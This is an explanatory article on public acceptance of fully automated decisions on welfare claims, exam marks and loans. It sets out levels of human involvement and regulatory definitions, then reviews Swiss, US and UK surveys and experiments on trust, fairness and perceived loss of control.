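# Public acceptance of automated decisions on welfare benefits, exam marks and loans without human oversight

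## What a decision without human oversight is

A fully automated decision takes effect on a person without any human having judged that person's case. Governments, exam boards and lenders can all make such decisions without artificial intelligence. For example, a short program can compare a claimant's savings with a legal limit and stop the payment if the savings are above it. Whether people accept such decisions depends on what is at stake and on what they take "automated" to mean.

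A man who has lost his job claims help with his rent. Software compares the income and savings on his form with the limits in the regulations and refuses him within seconds. He may lose his home, and he cannot apply elsewhere because only the state pays this benefit. A model marks a student's essay in her final exam. If the mark is a few points too low, she may miss the grade her university asked for. A self-employed plumber applies online for a loan to replace his van. A scoring model puts his risk of default above the bank's cut-off, and the website declines him. He can try another lender, but one that relies on the same credit records may well decline him too.

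Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists decisions about benefits, grades and credit among those that can significantly affect a person (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is "solely" automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

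### Four levels of human involvement

There are at least two intermediate arrangements between leaving a case to a person and leaving it to a machine. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) gave respondents in a Swiss survey four options, which also fit the cases above. Here, "AI" in the names of the options means any automated system, including one that only applies fixed rules.

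| Level | Benefit claim | Essay | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | A caseworker reads the claim and applies the regulations | An examiner reads and marks the script | A loan officer weighs the application |
| Human decides with AI advice | The caseworker sees a suggested award, then decides | The examiner sees a suggested mark, then sets the mark | The officer sees a risk score, then decides |
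| AI decides and a human checks | Software sets the award and a caseworker checks each one | A model marks and an examiner checks each script | A model approves or declines and an officer checks each result |
| AI only | Software refuses the claim and the letter goes out | The model's mark goes on the certificate | The website declines the applicant |

The Swiss wording in the third row, "a human should always check the decision and intervene if necessary", leaves open whether the refusal letter waits for the check. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this matters more than how much work the machine does. Under their causal test, the human is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and they can only stop or change it. If the caseworker is off sick, the claim sits in a queue when the human is a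 gate, but the refusal goes out when the human is a switch. An older scale of automation levels treats the two as only one step apart, placing a computer that acts once a human approves right next to one that acts unless a human vetoes in time.

Only the gate puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. That person may still not have thought about the case. A clerk might approve every output for lack of time or through automation bias (the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking). By Baum and Laux's definition, this clerk is still a gate. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study that borrows their scheme, adds that a human who approves everything supplies no oversight at all. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the clerk's position in the process and the second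 is about what the clerk contributes. The man claiming rent support would then have had a fully automated decision, even though a clerk signed it.

The ICO describes a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm, where a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. It classes these decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. A customer who challenges the result gets human review, in which a person takes a fresh look at that one decision. The ICO's companion guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls this later look "human intervention" and distinguishes it from human involvement in the original decision. A decision can therefore be fully automated and still fall under human oversight, because oversight includes the power to correct a decision after it has taken effect. The most extreme case is an AI-only decision that no person can check, correct or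 stop at any point.

Spot checks fall between full human oversight and none. If an exam board has examiners re-read one script in twenty, the other students still have a mark that no human judged. For that reason, the ICO does not count ad hoc spot-checking as human involvement. A board can still correct this year's marks if it holds back all results until the audit is over, but an audit after results day can only improve next year's marking.

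The level of human involvement can also vary within one institution. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers before accepting them, but rejects another with a click because their score was low. A lender could easily handle loans the same way, and the applicants who most wanted a human hearing would then not get one. It therefore makes more sense to assess the level for each decision than for a whole bank or ministry.

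The ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions, yet it says that when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card, the human who set that rule made the decision. A savings limit for a benefit seems similar to the payment card rule. But whether or not the person who set the limit counts as having made the decision, nobody has looked at the claimant's case.

### Three kinds of automation

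Public debate tends to treat "the algorithm" as one thing. The technology behind the three cases differs, and so do the mistakes it produces.

Benefit systems often run on fixed rules that policymakers write, programmers translate into code, and a computer applies to each claim. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, notes that machine learning (software that derives its own rules from data) has no obvious role in this. Fixed rules are attractive because two people with the same facts get the same answer whichever office they apply to. But programmers can make errors, or make policy without authority by settling ambiguities on their own. The form may also have no place to record a relevant fact. The chapter describes an American system for allotting state-funded carers in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no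 foot problems.

Statistical prediction works from other people's records. A lender takes thousands of past loans, notes who repaid, and uses a program to find which details on the application were associated with default. Suppose that 8 in 100 past borrowers with records like the plumber's defaulted, and that the bank declines anyone above 5 in 100. The bank turns him down, although 92 of those 100 borrowers repaid. The model may be accurate about the group, but his complaint is that he belongs to the 92, and the calculation cannot distinguish him from the other eight. One advantage of the method is that the bank has to state what it is trying to predict and can measure how well it succeeds, which it usually cannot do for a loan officer's hunch. The model behind England's 2020 exam grades also worked this way, predicting results for exams that students never sat.

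An automated essay marker, by contrast, assesses the student's own work. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a version in which developers train a model on essays that teachers have already marked, until it marks new essays much as the teachers would. This can even out the differences between strict and lenient markers. But good writers tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, so a model that rewards long words may agree with human examiners quite often without ever testing whether an argument holds together or its facts are right. That agreement makes the flaw hard to spot. (A newer method is to give a general-purpose language model the mark scheme and the script.) Although the trained model was built from other people's essays, its mark is supposed to describe the quality of this one, so the student can point to a paragraph it misjudged, while a borrower has nothing comparable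 to point to.

None of the three kinds is limited to one field. A welfare agency may use prediction to select claims for fraud checks, and a lender may apply a simple minimum-income rule before running any model. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) states that automated decision-making need not involve AI or complex algorithms.

Several of the scandals that influence public opinion involved no AI in today's sense. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, used simple arithmetic. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years using evidence from flawed Post Office software. That software did not learn from data, and the convictions were not fully automated decisions, because judges and juries reached the verdicts. A ban on machine learning would not remove the kind of system that worries someone who opposes "AI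 in the benefits office" because of Robodebt.

### Acceptance, trust, perceived fairness and legitimacy

Researchers ask people different questions about automated decisions, and the answers are not interchangeable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, cites an earlier examination of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers had studied trust inconsistently. The review also reports that definitions of algorithmic fairness vary.

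Acceptance is willingness to have a decision made in a given way. Trust is confidence that the system will get the decision right. Baumann and colleagues point out that trust may lead to acceptance but is not the same thing. Perceived fairness is a person's opinion of how fairly they were treated. Much of it concerns procedural fairness, which is whether the decision was reached fairly, not whether its result was good. Legitimacy concerns whether the institution is entitled to decide this way at all. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) put legitimacy before fairness because there is little point in asking how someone should use a power before asking whether they should have it.

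The plumber's case shows the difference between acceptance, trust, perceived fairness and legitimacy. He applies to the automated lender on a Sunday night because he needs the van on Monday and no other lender will answer before then, so he accepts the arrangement. He does not trust it, because he expects the model to misread his irregular income. If it approves him, he may be glad of the money and still think the procedure unfair because it took no account of the contracts he has lined up for the spring. His opinions do not settle whether the bank may properly leave such decisions to a model that an outside company built.

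Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which is people's belief that an institution is entitled to its power, from normative legitimacy, which is whether it actually is. Volkswagen and Enron, for example, had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap between belief and entitlement to be wider with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers look objective, and commercial secrecy hides how the systems work. In their view, automation raises a new question of legitimacy when it brings in a new party or enlarges an existing power, as when a software supplier ends up settling points of welfare policy. Automation does not always need a new justification, and a bank that sets loan terms may already have all the authority it needs.

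If this is right, neither 90 per cent support in a poll nor 10 per cent would show whether a benefits system is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt still think it is useful to measure what people believe, because institutions depend on public support and change their behaviour when they lose it.

### What surveys and vignette experiments can show

Estimating how many people in a population hold a view takes a lot of preparation, as a survey by Baumann and colleagues shows. A polling company recruited Swiss adults to quotas for age, gender and language region. Of the 2,318 people who began the first round in early 2022, 566 dropped out and 238 failed an attention check that told them to tick red and green as their favourite colours. That left 1,514. About half of these had a university-level degree, so the company weighted the answers to match the population on education, political orientation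 and the quota characteristics. Seventeen months later the researchers ran the survey again with 1,488 people. Repeating the same questions can show that opinion has changed but not why, because many things happen in seventeen months.

The meaning of the survey results depends on how the questions were worded. Before the main questions, respondents read that "AI" meant software that learns from data. The examples included digital assistants and facial recognition, and the definition expressly excluded film robots. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about attitudes to benefit software that follows fixed rules. Respondents then rated how acceptable they would find it if an AI system made each of seven decisions. One was a loan decision that relied on credit history, but none involved welfare claims or exam marking. Nothing in that question indicated whether a human checks the result.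 A separate question offered the four levels. The researchers merged the two middle levels into "human-AI collaboration" for one of their charts because they considered them very similar. On Baum and Laux's view, this combines arrangements that can differ in kind.

Surveys are poor at showing whether people who object to automated refusals of benefits are bothered by the automation or the refusal. A vignette experiment can separate the two. Researchers write versions of a short invented case that differ only in, for example, whether a caseworker or software refuses the claim, and randomly assign participants to read one of them. If the software group rates the refusal as less fair, the change of decision-maker explains the difference, allowing for sampling error. Adding versions in which the claim succeeds shows whether people object to software only when it turns the claimant down. *Factors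 Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) sets out two predictions that suit this approach: that people will see a process as fairer when it is more transparent, and when humans are more involved in it.

The result is precise, but it describes only the effect of one change in one story. It does not show what share of the public would accept the system, particularly if the participants are students or people who take online surveys for pay. "Human involvement" in a story can also mean anything from a careful caseworker to a clerk who approves everything. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, predicts that judgements of fairness will vary considerably between forms of oversight and calls for more detailed research on them.

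In both methods, people answer about decisions that will not affect them. Someone who tells a pollster that automated lending is unacceptable may still apply for an instant loan. People's behaviour is stronger evidence of acceptance than their answers, but only if they have a choice. A borrower can often pick a lender with human staff, but a claimant who can get the benefit only through an automated portal will use it whether or not they approve of it.

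## How many people accept fully automated decisions

Fewer than one person in ten chooses a fully automated decision in surveys that also offer options involving a human. These surveys were conducted in the United States and Switzerland and covered loans and university admission, but not benefit claims or exam marks. Support rises to about a third, and sometimes to nearly half, when researchers ask only whether an AI decision would be acceptable or whether AI would be beneficial, without specifying a human's role.

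### Support for decisions with no human involved

The most recent figures come from Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor, which surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The survey covered decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, thought AI should not be used at all.

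Most people who object to fully automated decisions still do not accept AI when a human stays in charge. In the same survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and 26 per cent would let it do so for parole. Fewer than 44 per cent would let AI either assist with hiring or make the final decision.

PureSpectrum, a market research company, recruited the respondents online using quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Because this was not a random sample, a conventional margin of error does not apply. People who take online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than the average American, so any resulting bias would inflate acceptance. The researchers tried to limit this bias by weighting the answers for internet use, among other characteristics.

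The result is at least consistent with the project's previous wave. Rutgers University surveyed 5,139 US adults and 1,728 New Jersey residents between 30 July and 18 August 2025. Among the New Jersey residents, 7 to 9 per cent said they would leave the final decision to AI on loans, college admission, hiring, parole and medical priority.

The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues found a similar figure for full automation but a much lower one for excluding AI. They asked respondents for the "optimal way" to make seven decisions and offered the four levels of human involvement, from "AI only" to "human only". The table shows the average across the seven decisions.

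| Preferred arrangement | January–February 2022 | July–August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides and a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decides with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

These averages combine very different decisions, from spotting fake news on a social network to ending a patient's therapy. Only about 3 per cent thought AI without human oversight was acceptable for ending therapy. People objected less to AI in loan decisions. On a scale where 1 means AI only and 4 means human only, the average preference for loans was 2.55 in 2022 and 2.81 in 2023. (A note to one of the paper's tables reverses this scale, but the results make sense only if higher numbers mean more human control.) The shares in the table imply averages for all seven decisions of about 2.72 in 2022 and 2.86 in 2023. So in 2022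 the Swiss wanted noticeably less human control over loans than over the other decisions on average, but most of that difference had gone by 2023.

No large group in either the United States or Switzerland wants such decisions made without a human. About half of Americans want no AI at all in them, compared with only a quarter of the Swiss, but the reason for this difference is unclear. The Rutgers survey took place three years after the Swiss one and covered a different set of decisions. The Swiss respondents could also choose between two ways to keep a human involved without rejecting AI, and two thirds chose one of these in 2023.

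### Benefit claims, loans and marking

The most detailed British evidence is in the second wave of *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that covers both benefit claims and loans. The sample was 3,513 UK residents, who responded between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They were 62 per cent of those invited from a panel whose members the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had picked at random, so the survey is a better guide to national opinion than an online quota sample.

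Respondents rated how beneficial they thought each of eight uses of AI would be and how much it concerned them. For assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, 47 per cent saw a benefit and 59 per cent were concerned, so some people held both opinions. The researchers subtracted each person's concern from the benefit that person saw. On average, concern outweighed benefit for welfare claims, but the reverse was true for assessing whether someone will repay a loan.

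Respondents also picked specific benefits and concerns from a list, and could choose as many as they liked.

| Share of UK respondents | Welfare eligibility | Loan repayment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of this use of AI | 18% | 24% |
| **Benefits** | | |
| Faster | 52% | 58% |
| Saves money on staff | 43% | 36% |
| Less likely than staff to discriminate | 39% | 44% |
| Less human error | 39% | 41% |
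| More accurate than staff | 23% | 30% |
| **Concerns** | | |
| Less able than staff to take account of individual circumstances | 60% | 59% |
| Staff will rely on it too heavily | 60% | 57% |
| Hard to understand how it reaches decisions | 54% | 54% |
| Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 52% | 48% |
| Could share personal information with third parties | 47% | 47% |
| Less accurate than staff | 35% | 25% |
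| More likely than staff to discriminate | 14% | 16% |

People's main concerns are almost the same for the two decisions, so they do not explain why people are warier about welfare. Expectations of accuracy differ more. For welfare claims, 35 per cent expected AI to be less accurate than staff and 23 per cent expected it to be more accurate. For loans, 25 per cent expected it to be less accurate and 30 per cent expected it to be more accurate. One possible reason, which the survey did not test, is that banks already hold much of a borrower's history as figures, while a welfare claim may depend on facts about someone's health or household that are hard to record on a form.

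Some of the answers also favoured automation. For both decisions, nearly three times as many people expected AI to discriminate less than staff as expected it to discriminate more. Over half expected it to be faster, which matters to a claimant who needs rent money or a plumber who needs a van.

These findings do not show whether people accept decisions made without human involvement. One of the two most common concerns about welfare assessment was that officers would rely too heavily on the technology instead of using their professional judgement. This can happen only if officers are still involved, so the respondents who selected this concern were apparently not thinking of fully automated decisions.

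There is less evidence on marking. In the third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, respondents chose between pairs of possible uses of AI. They were averse to AI marking students' homework and to AI assessing the risk that someone will fail to repay a loan. They were particularly positive about AI that detects cancer or identifies people who need financial support. The homework result may not apply to exam marks, because a final exam matters more. The finding on financial support covers identifying people who need help but not deciding their claims, where software can do more harm because a rejection can leave someone without money.

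The American figure on college admission cannot be used for exam marks either, because an admissions decision assesses an applicant, while a mark is supposed to describe one piece of work. In the Rutgers survey, 77 per cent of respondents wanted schools to tell people when AI evaluates students, but many of them may still object to the evaluation itself.

### Change over time

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two Swiss waves, which were seventeen months apart. From the first wave to the second, the average share calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent, and the share calling it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1 to 10.5 per cent. The shares giving milder answers hardly changed. In the caption to their main chart, Baumann and colleagues report a statistically significant drop in acceptance for four of the seven decisions, but in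 the text they report five. The demand for human control also rose significantly for five decisions, so they may have mixed up the two results in the text.

Most of the shift came from people who had been willing to give AI some role. Support for "Human only" rose by more than seven points, while support for "AI decides and a human checks" fell the most. Support for "AI only" also fell, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

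In Britain, concern about AI in welfare assessment rose from 44 per cent in the first wave, in 2022/23, to 59 per cent in the second. NatCen calls this the sharpest rise among the six uses covered in both waves. Concern about the security of personal information in these assessments also rose, from 19 to 33 per cent. People's views of the technology's benefits stayed fairly stable.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that comparisons between the two waves indicate trends but are not conclusive evidence of change. The two waves had different respondents. The first covered Great Britain, and the second added Northern Ireland. The second also deliberately included extra people from some groups, although weighting should correct for that. The published findings are also inconsistent. The institute reports that concern rose for all six uses, while NatCen reports a rise for all except driverless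 cars. For welfare in the first wave, the institute's summary puts benefit ahead of concern, but its detailed findings put concern ahead. A fifteen-point rise is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its exact size deserves little weight.

The American trend is less clear because the published results mostly track feelings about AI in general. In the Rutgers University surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in summer 2026. Confidence that AI will act in the public interest barely changed, at 46 per cent, while the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll, also found that use was increasing while opinions became more negative. There is little sign so far that people accept automated decisions more as they get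 used to chatbots. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of people who used AI every day were worried about it, against half of all adults.

Resistance to automated decisions also predates chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), based on a survey conducted from 29 May to 11 June that year, found that 68 per cent of Americans thought it unacceptable for companies to use a "personal finance score" calculated by a program from consumer data. While 54 per cent thought such a program would do a good job of helping businesses find new customers, only 32 per cent thought it fair to judge consumers this way, so doubts about whether the technology works cannot account for all of the opposition. Privacy was the leading objection, mentioned by 26 per cent of the score's opponents in their own words. Someone who objects to a company gathering her data might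 not mind a bank automating a decision about her existing account, so the 68 per cent is a poor baseline for loans today.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces surveys from 2022 to 2025 in which the polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries an even broader question, whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Optimism grew unevenly over the period. This result does not contradict the Swiss one, because a person can be pleased with a translation app and still want a human to decide her benefit claim.

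### Differences between groups

People on low incomes are among the least enthusiastic about AI in Britain. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 63 per cent of all respondents were not comfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. The figure was slightly higher among those with a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size (68 per cent), and those with few digital skills (69 per cent). People on low incomes also saw less benefit relative to concern for most of the eight AI uses in the survey, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, ethnicity, digital skills and other characteristics. The institute suggests that they may worry about access, fairness and bias in decisions that affect their finances, such as those on benefits and loans. The survey did not compare benefit claimants with everyone else, and low income is only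 a rough proxy for claiming benefits.

Among Black respondents, 71 per cent were concerned about AI in welfare assessment, compared with 59 per cent of the public. Only 198 Black people took part, so the margin of error for their responses is at least six percentage points. They also tended to see more concern than benefit in most uses of AI, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Differences in income or age, for example, may therefore explain part of the gap. Asian respondents were more likely than others to see a net benefit in most uses, so ethnic minority opinion is not uniform.

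The evidence on education conflicts. Swiss respondents with a university degree accepted AI decisions more readily than those with only a general education, and for loans the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale between the waves. In Britain, graduates were less likely than non-graduates to think that the benefits outweigh the concerns for most uses of AI. The results may differ because Swiss respondents were asked about AI making a decision, while British respondents were asked about the merits of a technology. An educated person could well be comfortable with an automated credit decision and still have more worries about AI. The countries may also differ. The British results do not fit the idea that people oppose automation because they lack education.

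Swiss women were not significantly less accepting of automated lending than men, but they were clearly more sceptical about automated medical decisions. Swiss men's acceptance fell significantly between the survey waves only for loans. In Britain, men were more likely than women to see a net benefit in nearly all of the eight uses.

NatCen (2025) found that people with authoritarian views were more positive than those with libertarian views about AI that determines welfare eligibility and about facial recognition in policing. People on the right were more likely to think that the benefits outweigh the concerns for a range of AI uses. The difference over welfare may partly reflect views on welfare itself, since people who want stricter checks on claimants have a reason to like a system that is supposed to provide them.

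In the United States, confidence in AI has changed quickly within each party. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, this had fallen to 44 per cent of Democrats and risen to 56 per cent of Republicans. These shifts were not visible in the overall figure of 46 per cent. They suggest that general confidence in AI depends partly on who is in power or who is promoting the technology, and so is a weak guide to opinions about a particular decision. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

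### How question wording changes the answer

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys that ask the same people two questions. In 2022, an average of 36 per cent of the Swiss answers rated a decision "made by an AI system" as rather or definitely acceptable, but only 8 per cent chose "AI only" as the best way to make it. So at least three quarters of the answers that accepted an AI decision came from people who would prefer to have a human involved. In 2023 the figures were 32 and 7 per cent. Supporters and opponents of automating loan or benefit decisions could both accurately quote the same survey, depending on which question they chose.

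Asking about comfort produces a different result from asking what should be allowed. In the UK, 63 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, but only 37 per cent said, in answer to another question, that humans and not computers should make such decisions. Many people seem to dislike the prospect but would not rule it out. Among people aged 55 and over, the most common answer was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, while those aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it makes the system less accurate.

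Acceptance also depends on the task described in the question. In April 2025, 27 per cent of Americans polled said they would be comfortable with banks using an AI tool to screen loan applications, and 67 per cent said they would not (Quinnipiac University, 2025). The 27 per cent is about three times the share in the Rutgers survey who would let AI make the final decision on loans. "Screen" could mean that the software rejects applicants, or that it sorts applications before a loan officer reads them. The polls also used different samples more than a year apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

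People also answer differently when they have to rank uses of AI. Loan assessment did well in the Ada Lovelace survey, where respondents rated it on its own, and badly in the UK government's survey, where they had to choose between it and another use. Few people would pick credit scoring over cancer detection, but that does not mean people want credit scoring abolished.

The effect of saying "AI" instead of "algorithm" is harder to determine. Pew asked about algorithms in 2018 and Rutgers asked about AI in 2026, but the decisions, samples and years also differed. To isolate the effect of the word, researchers would have to ask otherwise identical questions, using "AI" for half the respondents and "algorithm" for the other half. The definition given with the term may matter just as much. The Ada Lovelace survey defined AI as computers performing complex tasks "commonly thought to require human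 reasoning and logic". Unlike the Swiss definition, this could easily include a program that applies fixed benefit rules.

Safeguards also affect how people answer. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72 per cent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent in the first wave of the survey. A procedure for appealing against AI decisions was chosen by 65 per cent, and information on how the system had reached a decision about them by 61 per cent. The UK government likewise found that risks deter people less when there are clear and effective ways of reducing them. But people who would be more comfortable with all of these safeguards might still want a caseworker to decide.

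People appear to value explanations more than promised gains in accuracy. Respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute survey were told that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how. Even so, 62 per cent wanted an explanation to accompany every decision, and only 8 per cent thought accuracy more important. The question did not specify how much accuracy would be lost, and respondents who would accept one extra mistake in a thousand decisions in exchange for explanations might not accept one in ten.

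Hardly any of these questions specify the delay or expense of a human decision either. A claimant might prefer a caseworker if both routes took a day, but software if the caseworker took six weeks. When surveys leave out the waiting time, people may imagine a human who is careful, available and costs nothing, which probably makes automation look worse than it would in a real office.

### Opinions about systems few people have heard of

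In 2024, only 18 per cent of UK respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also found low awareness in the first wave of the survey. Over four fifths of those who gave an opinion on this use in 2024 therefore probably formed it on the spot. Such opinions are sincere, but a news story about a wrongly stopped benefit could change them within weeks.

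For both welfare and loans, people who had heard of a use were generally more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. This doesn't show that publicity would increase acceptance, because people who follow technology may be both better informed and keener on it to begin with. Hearing about a use through a scandal may well make people less accepting of it.

Familiarity with AI is also a poor measure of knowledge of it. Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, about what a person would get by guessing between two answers. Daily users scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

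Experience of automated decisions is even harder to measure. The Ada Lovelace researchers did not ask whether people had been through an AI-supported loan decision, because they thought most would find it difficult to tell. Someone may have had their credit limit set by software for years and still tell a pollster in good faith that they would never accept such a thing. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. Without that disclosure, surveys will keep recording what people imagine automated decisions to be like, even when respondents have already been subject to them.

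None of these surveys asks the same people about benefit claims, exam marks and loans while stating that no human will review the case. The Rutgers questions rule out human supervision but omit benefits and marks. The Ada Lovelace survey covers benefits and loans but doesn't specify the caseworker's role. The UK government's survey covers all three areas, but it asks about homework rather than exams, and about offering help rather than deciding a claim. The figure of under one in ten is therefore reasonably reliable for American loans, but applying it to benefit claims and exam marks is an extrapolation. It is probably too high for benefits, because the British public is warier of AI in welfare than in lending.

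## Why the absence of a human makes people uncomfortable

People who object to fully automated decisions tend to say that the system ignores what makes their case different, that nobody heard them, that being scored is degrading, or that they have lost control. Experiments give some support to all four reasons. But much of the discomfort comes from expecting mistakes, secrecy or an unresponsive office, which people can also encounter when humans make every decision.

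### An experiment on tax, welfare and bail

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how descriptions of AI in public services affect people's sense of control. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, an online panel, and built the sample to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. The analysis covered 1,198 people. Each person read three descriptions of public services, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. Each description was randomly chosen from five versions.

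In the human version of the welfare story, officials check documents by hand, often take four to six weeks over a standard claim, and sometimes overlook papers or decide inconsistently. In the second version, an AI system processes every claim within days, applies the criteria consistently and saves money. The other three versions repeat these benefits but each adds a problem: staff cuts have left the office dependent on the AI, refusals are hard to challenge, or nobody knows what criteria the system uses. After each story, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control on seven-point scales. One statement about control was that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect their lives.

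The table gives the change in points compared with the human version. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance at the 5 per cent threshold.

| Version | Trust, all services | Loss of control, all services | Trust, welfare | Loss of control, welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits only | +0.51 | +0.36 | +0.67 | +0.23* |
| Office depends on the AI | −0.51 | +1.29 | −0.24* | +1.20 |
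| Refusals hard to challenge | −0.45 | +1.22 | −0.20* | +1.14 |
| Criteria unknown | −0.55 | +1.29 | −0.40 | +1.34 |

Reading about a quicker and cheaper service made people trust the government more but feel less in control. When people read only about these advantages, the effect on their sense of control was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about any one of the three problems had an effect more than three times as large, and between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of these readers, depending on the problem, wanted the state to use less AI.

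Wuttke and colleagues describe the loss of control after reading only about AI's advantages as robust across all three services, but for welfare the effect narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.056). Trust also fell less for welfare, where only one of the three problems, unknown criteria, reliably lowered it. Readers may have given more weight to speed when a claimant was waiting for money, though the experiment did not test this.

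No version of the experiment described a human-run office with secret criteria or an obstructive appeals process, so the results cannot show whether people mind these things more when a machine is involved. In the version where refusals were hard to challenge, a human supervisor officially approved every welfare decision but hardly ever reviewed one properly, and the sense of lost control still rose by more than a point. The questions also covered control over government decisions in general, not a claimant's influence over her own case.

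A pre-test with 301 other people suggests that readers infer some problems that a story doesn't mention. Agreement that the government could no longer function without AI rose by 1.57 points when the story described such dependence, and by 0.81 points when it mentioned only benefits.

### "The system ignores what is particular to me"

This complaint can be set out as three premises:

1. A fair decision takes account of every fact about a person that bears on it.
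2. An automated system can use only the kinds of fact its designers provided for.
3. A human decision-maker would notice the other facts and act on them.

If all three are true, a fully automated decision will be less fair than a human one whenever someone's circumstances are unusual.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues heard versions of this complaint when they interviewed 19 people in a small UK city for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). The participants discussed made-up cases of automated decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. "I think the bank ought to know a bit more about you," one said. Another pointed out that nobody knew why a past borrower had failed to repay, and that he might have fallen terminally ill. Every case ended badly for the person in it and none had a human decision-maker, so the interviews show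 what people complain about but not whether they would complain less about a loan officer.

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports an experiment comparing how people judge decisions made by humans and by algorithms. In September 2016, 228 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read about one workplace decision, made either by a manager or by an algorithm acting "without human intervention". They rated the decision's fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

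| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling a café worker in at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating staff from recordings of their calls | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The differences for maintenance and shifts were not statistically significant, but those for hiring and evaluation were large. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer for hiring and evaluation, because these leave the most room for a manager's bias. Instead, many participants said that an algorithm has no intuition, looks for keywords and cannot judge a tone of voice. On average, fewer than 30 people read each version, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

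Opinions about what a machine can judge are not fixed, however. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and more when the same task is made to seem objective. In one test, described in Boston University's summary of the research, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice if it presented numerical data as the best basis for choosing a partner. Castelo and colleagues report four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. A ministry could probably win more acceptance for the same benefit software by describing its job as checking figures instead of assessing need, though this would not make the software better at either task.

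Each premise can be disputed. A decision can be fair without considering every relevant fact. For example, a fixed savings limit ignores how badly each claimant needs the money so that all claimants are treated alike. Someone who thinks this tradeoff is wrong is objecting to the rule, whether a person or a computer applies it.

The limits on what a system can use are not permanent either. Designers can add questions to the form, and a language model can process a claimant's attached letter, though it may misread it. One participant interviewed by Binns and colleagues suggested that a bank could "just make the algorithm more complicated".

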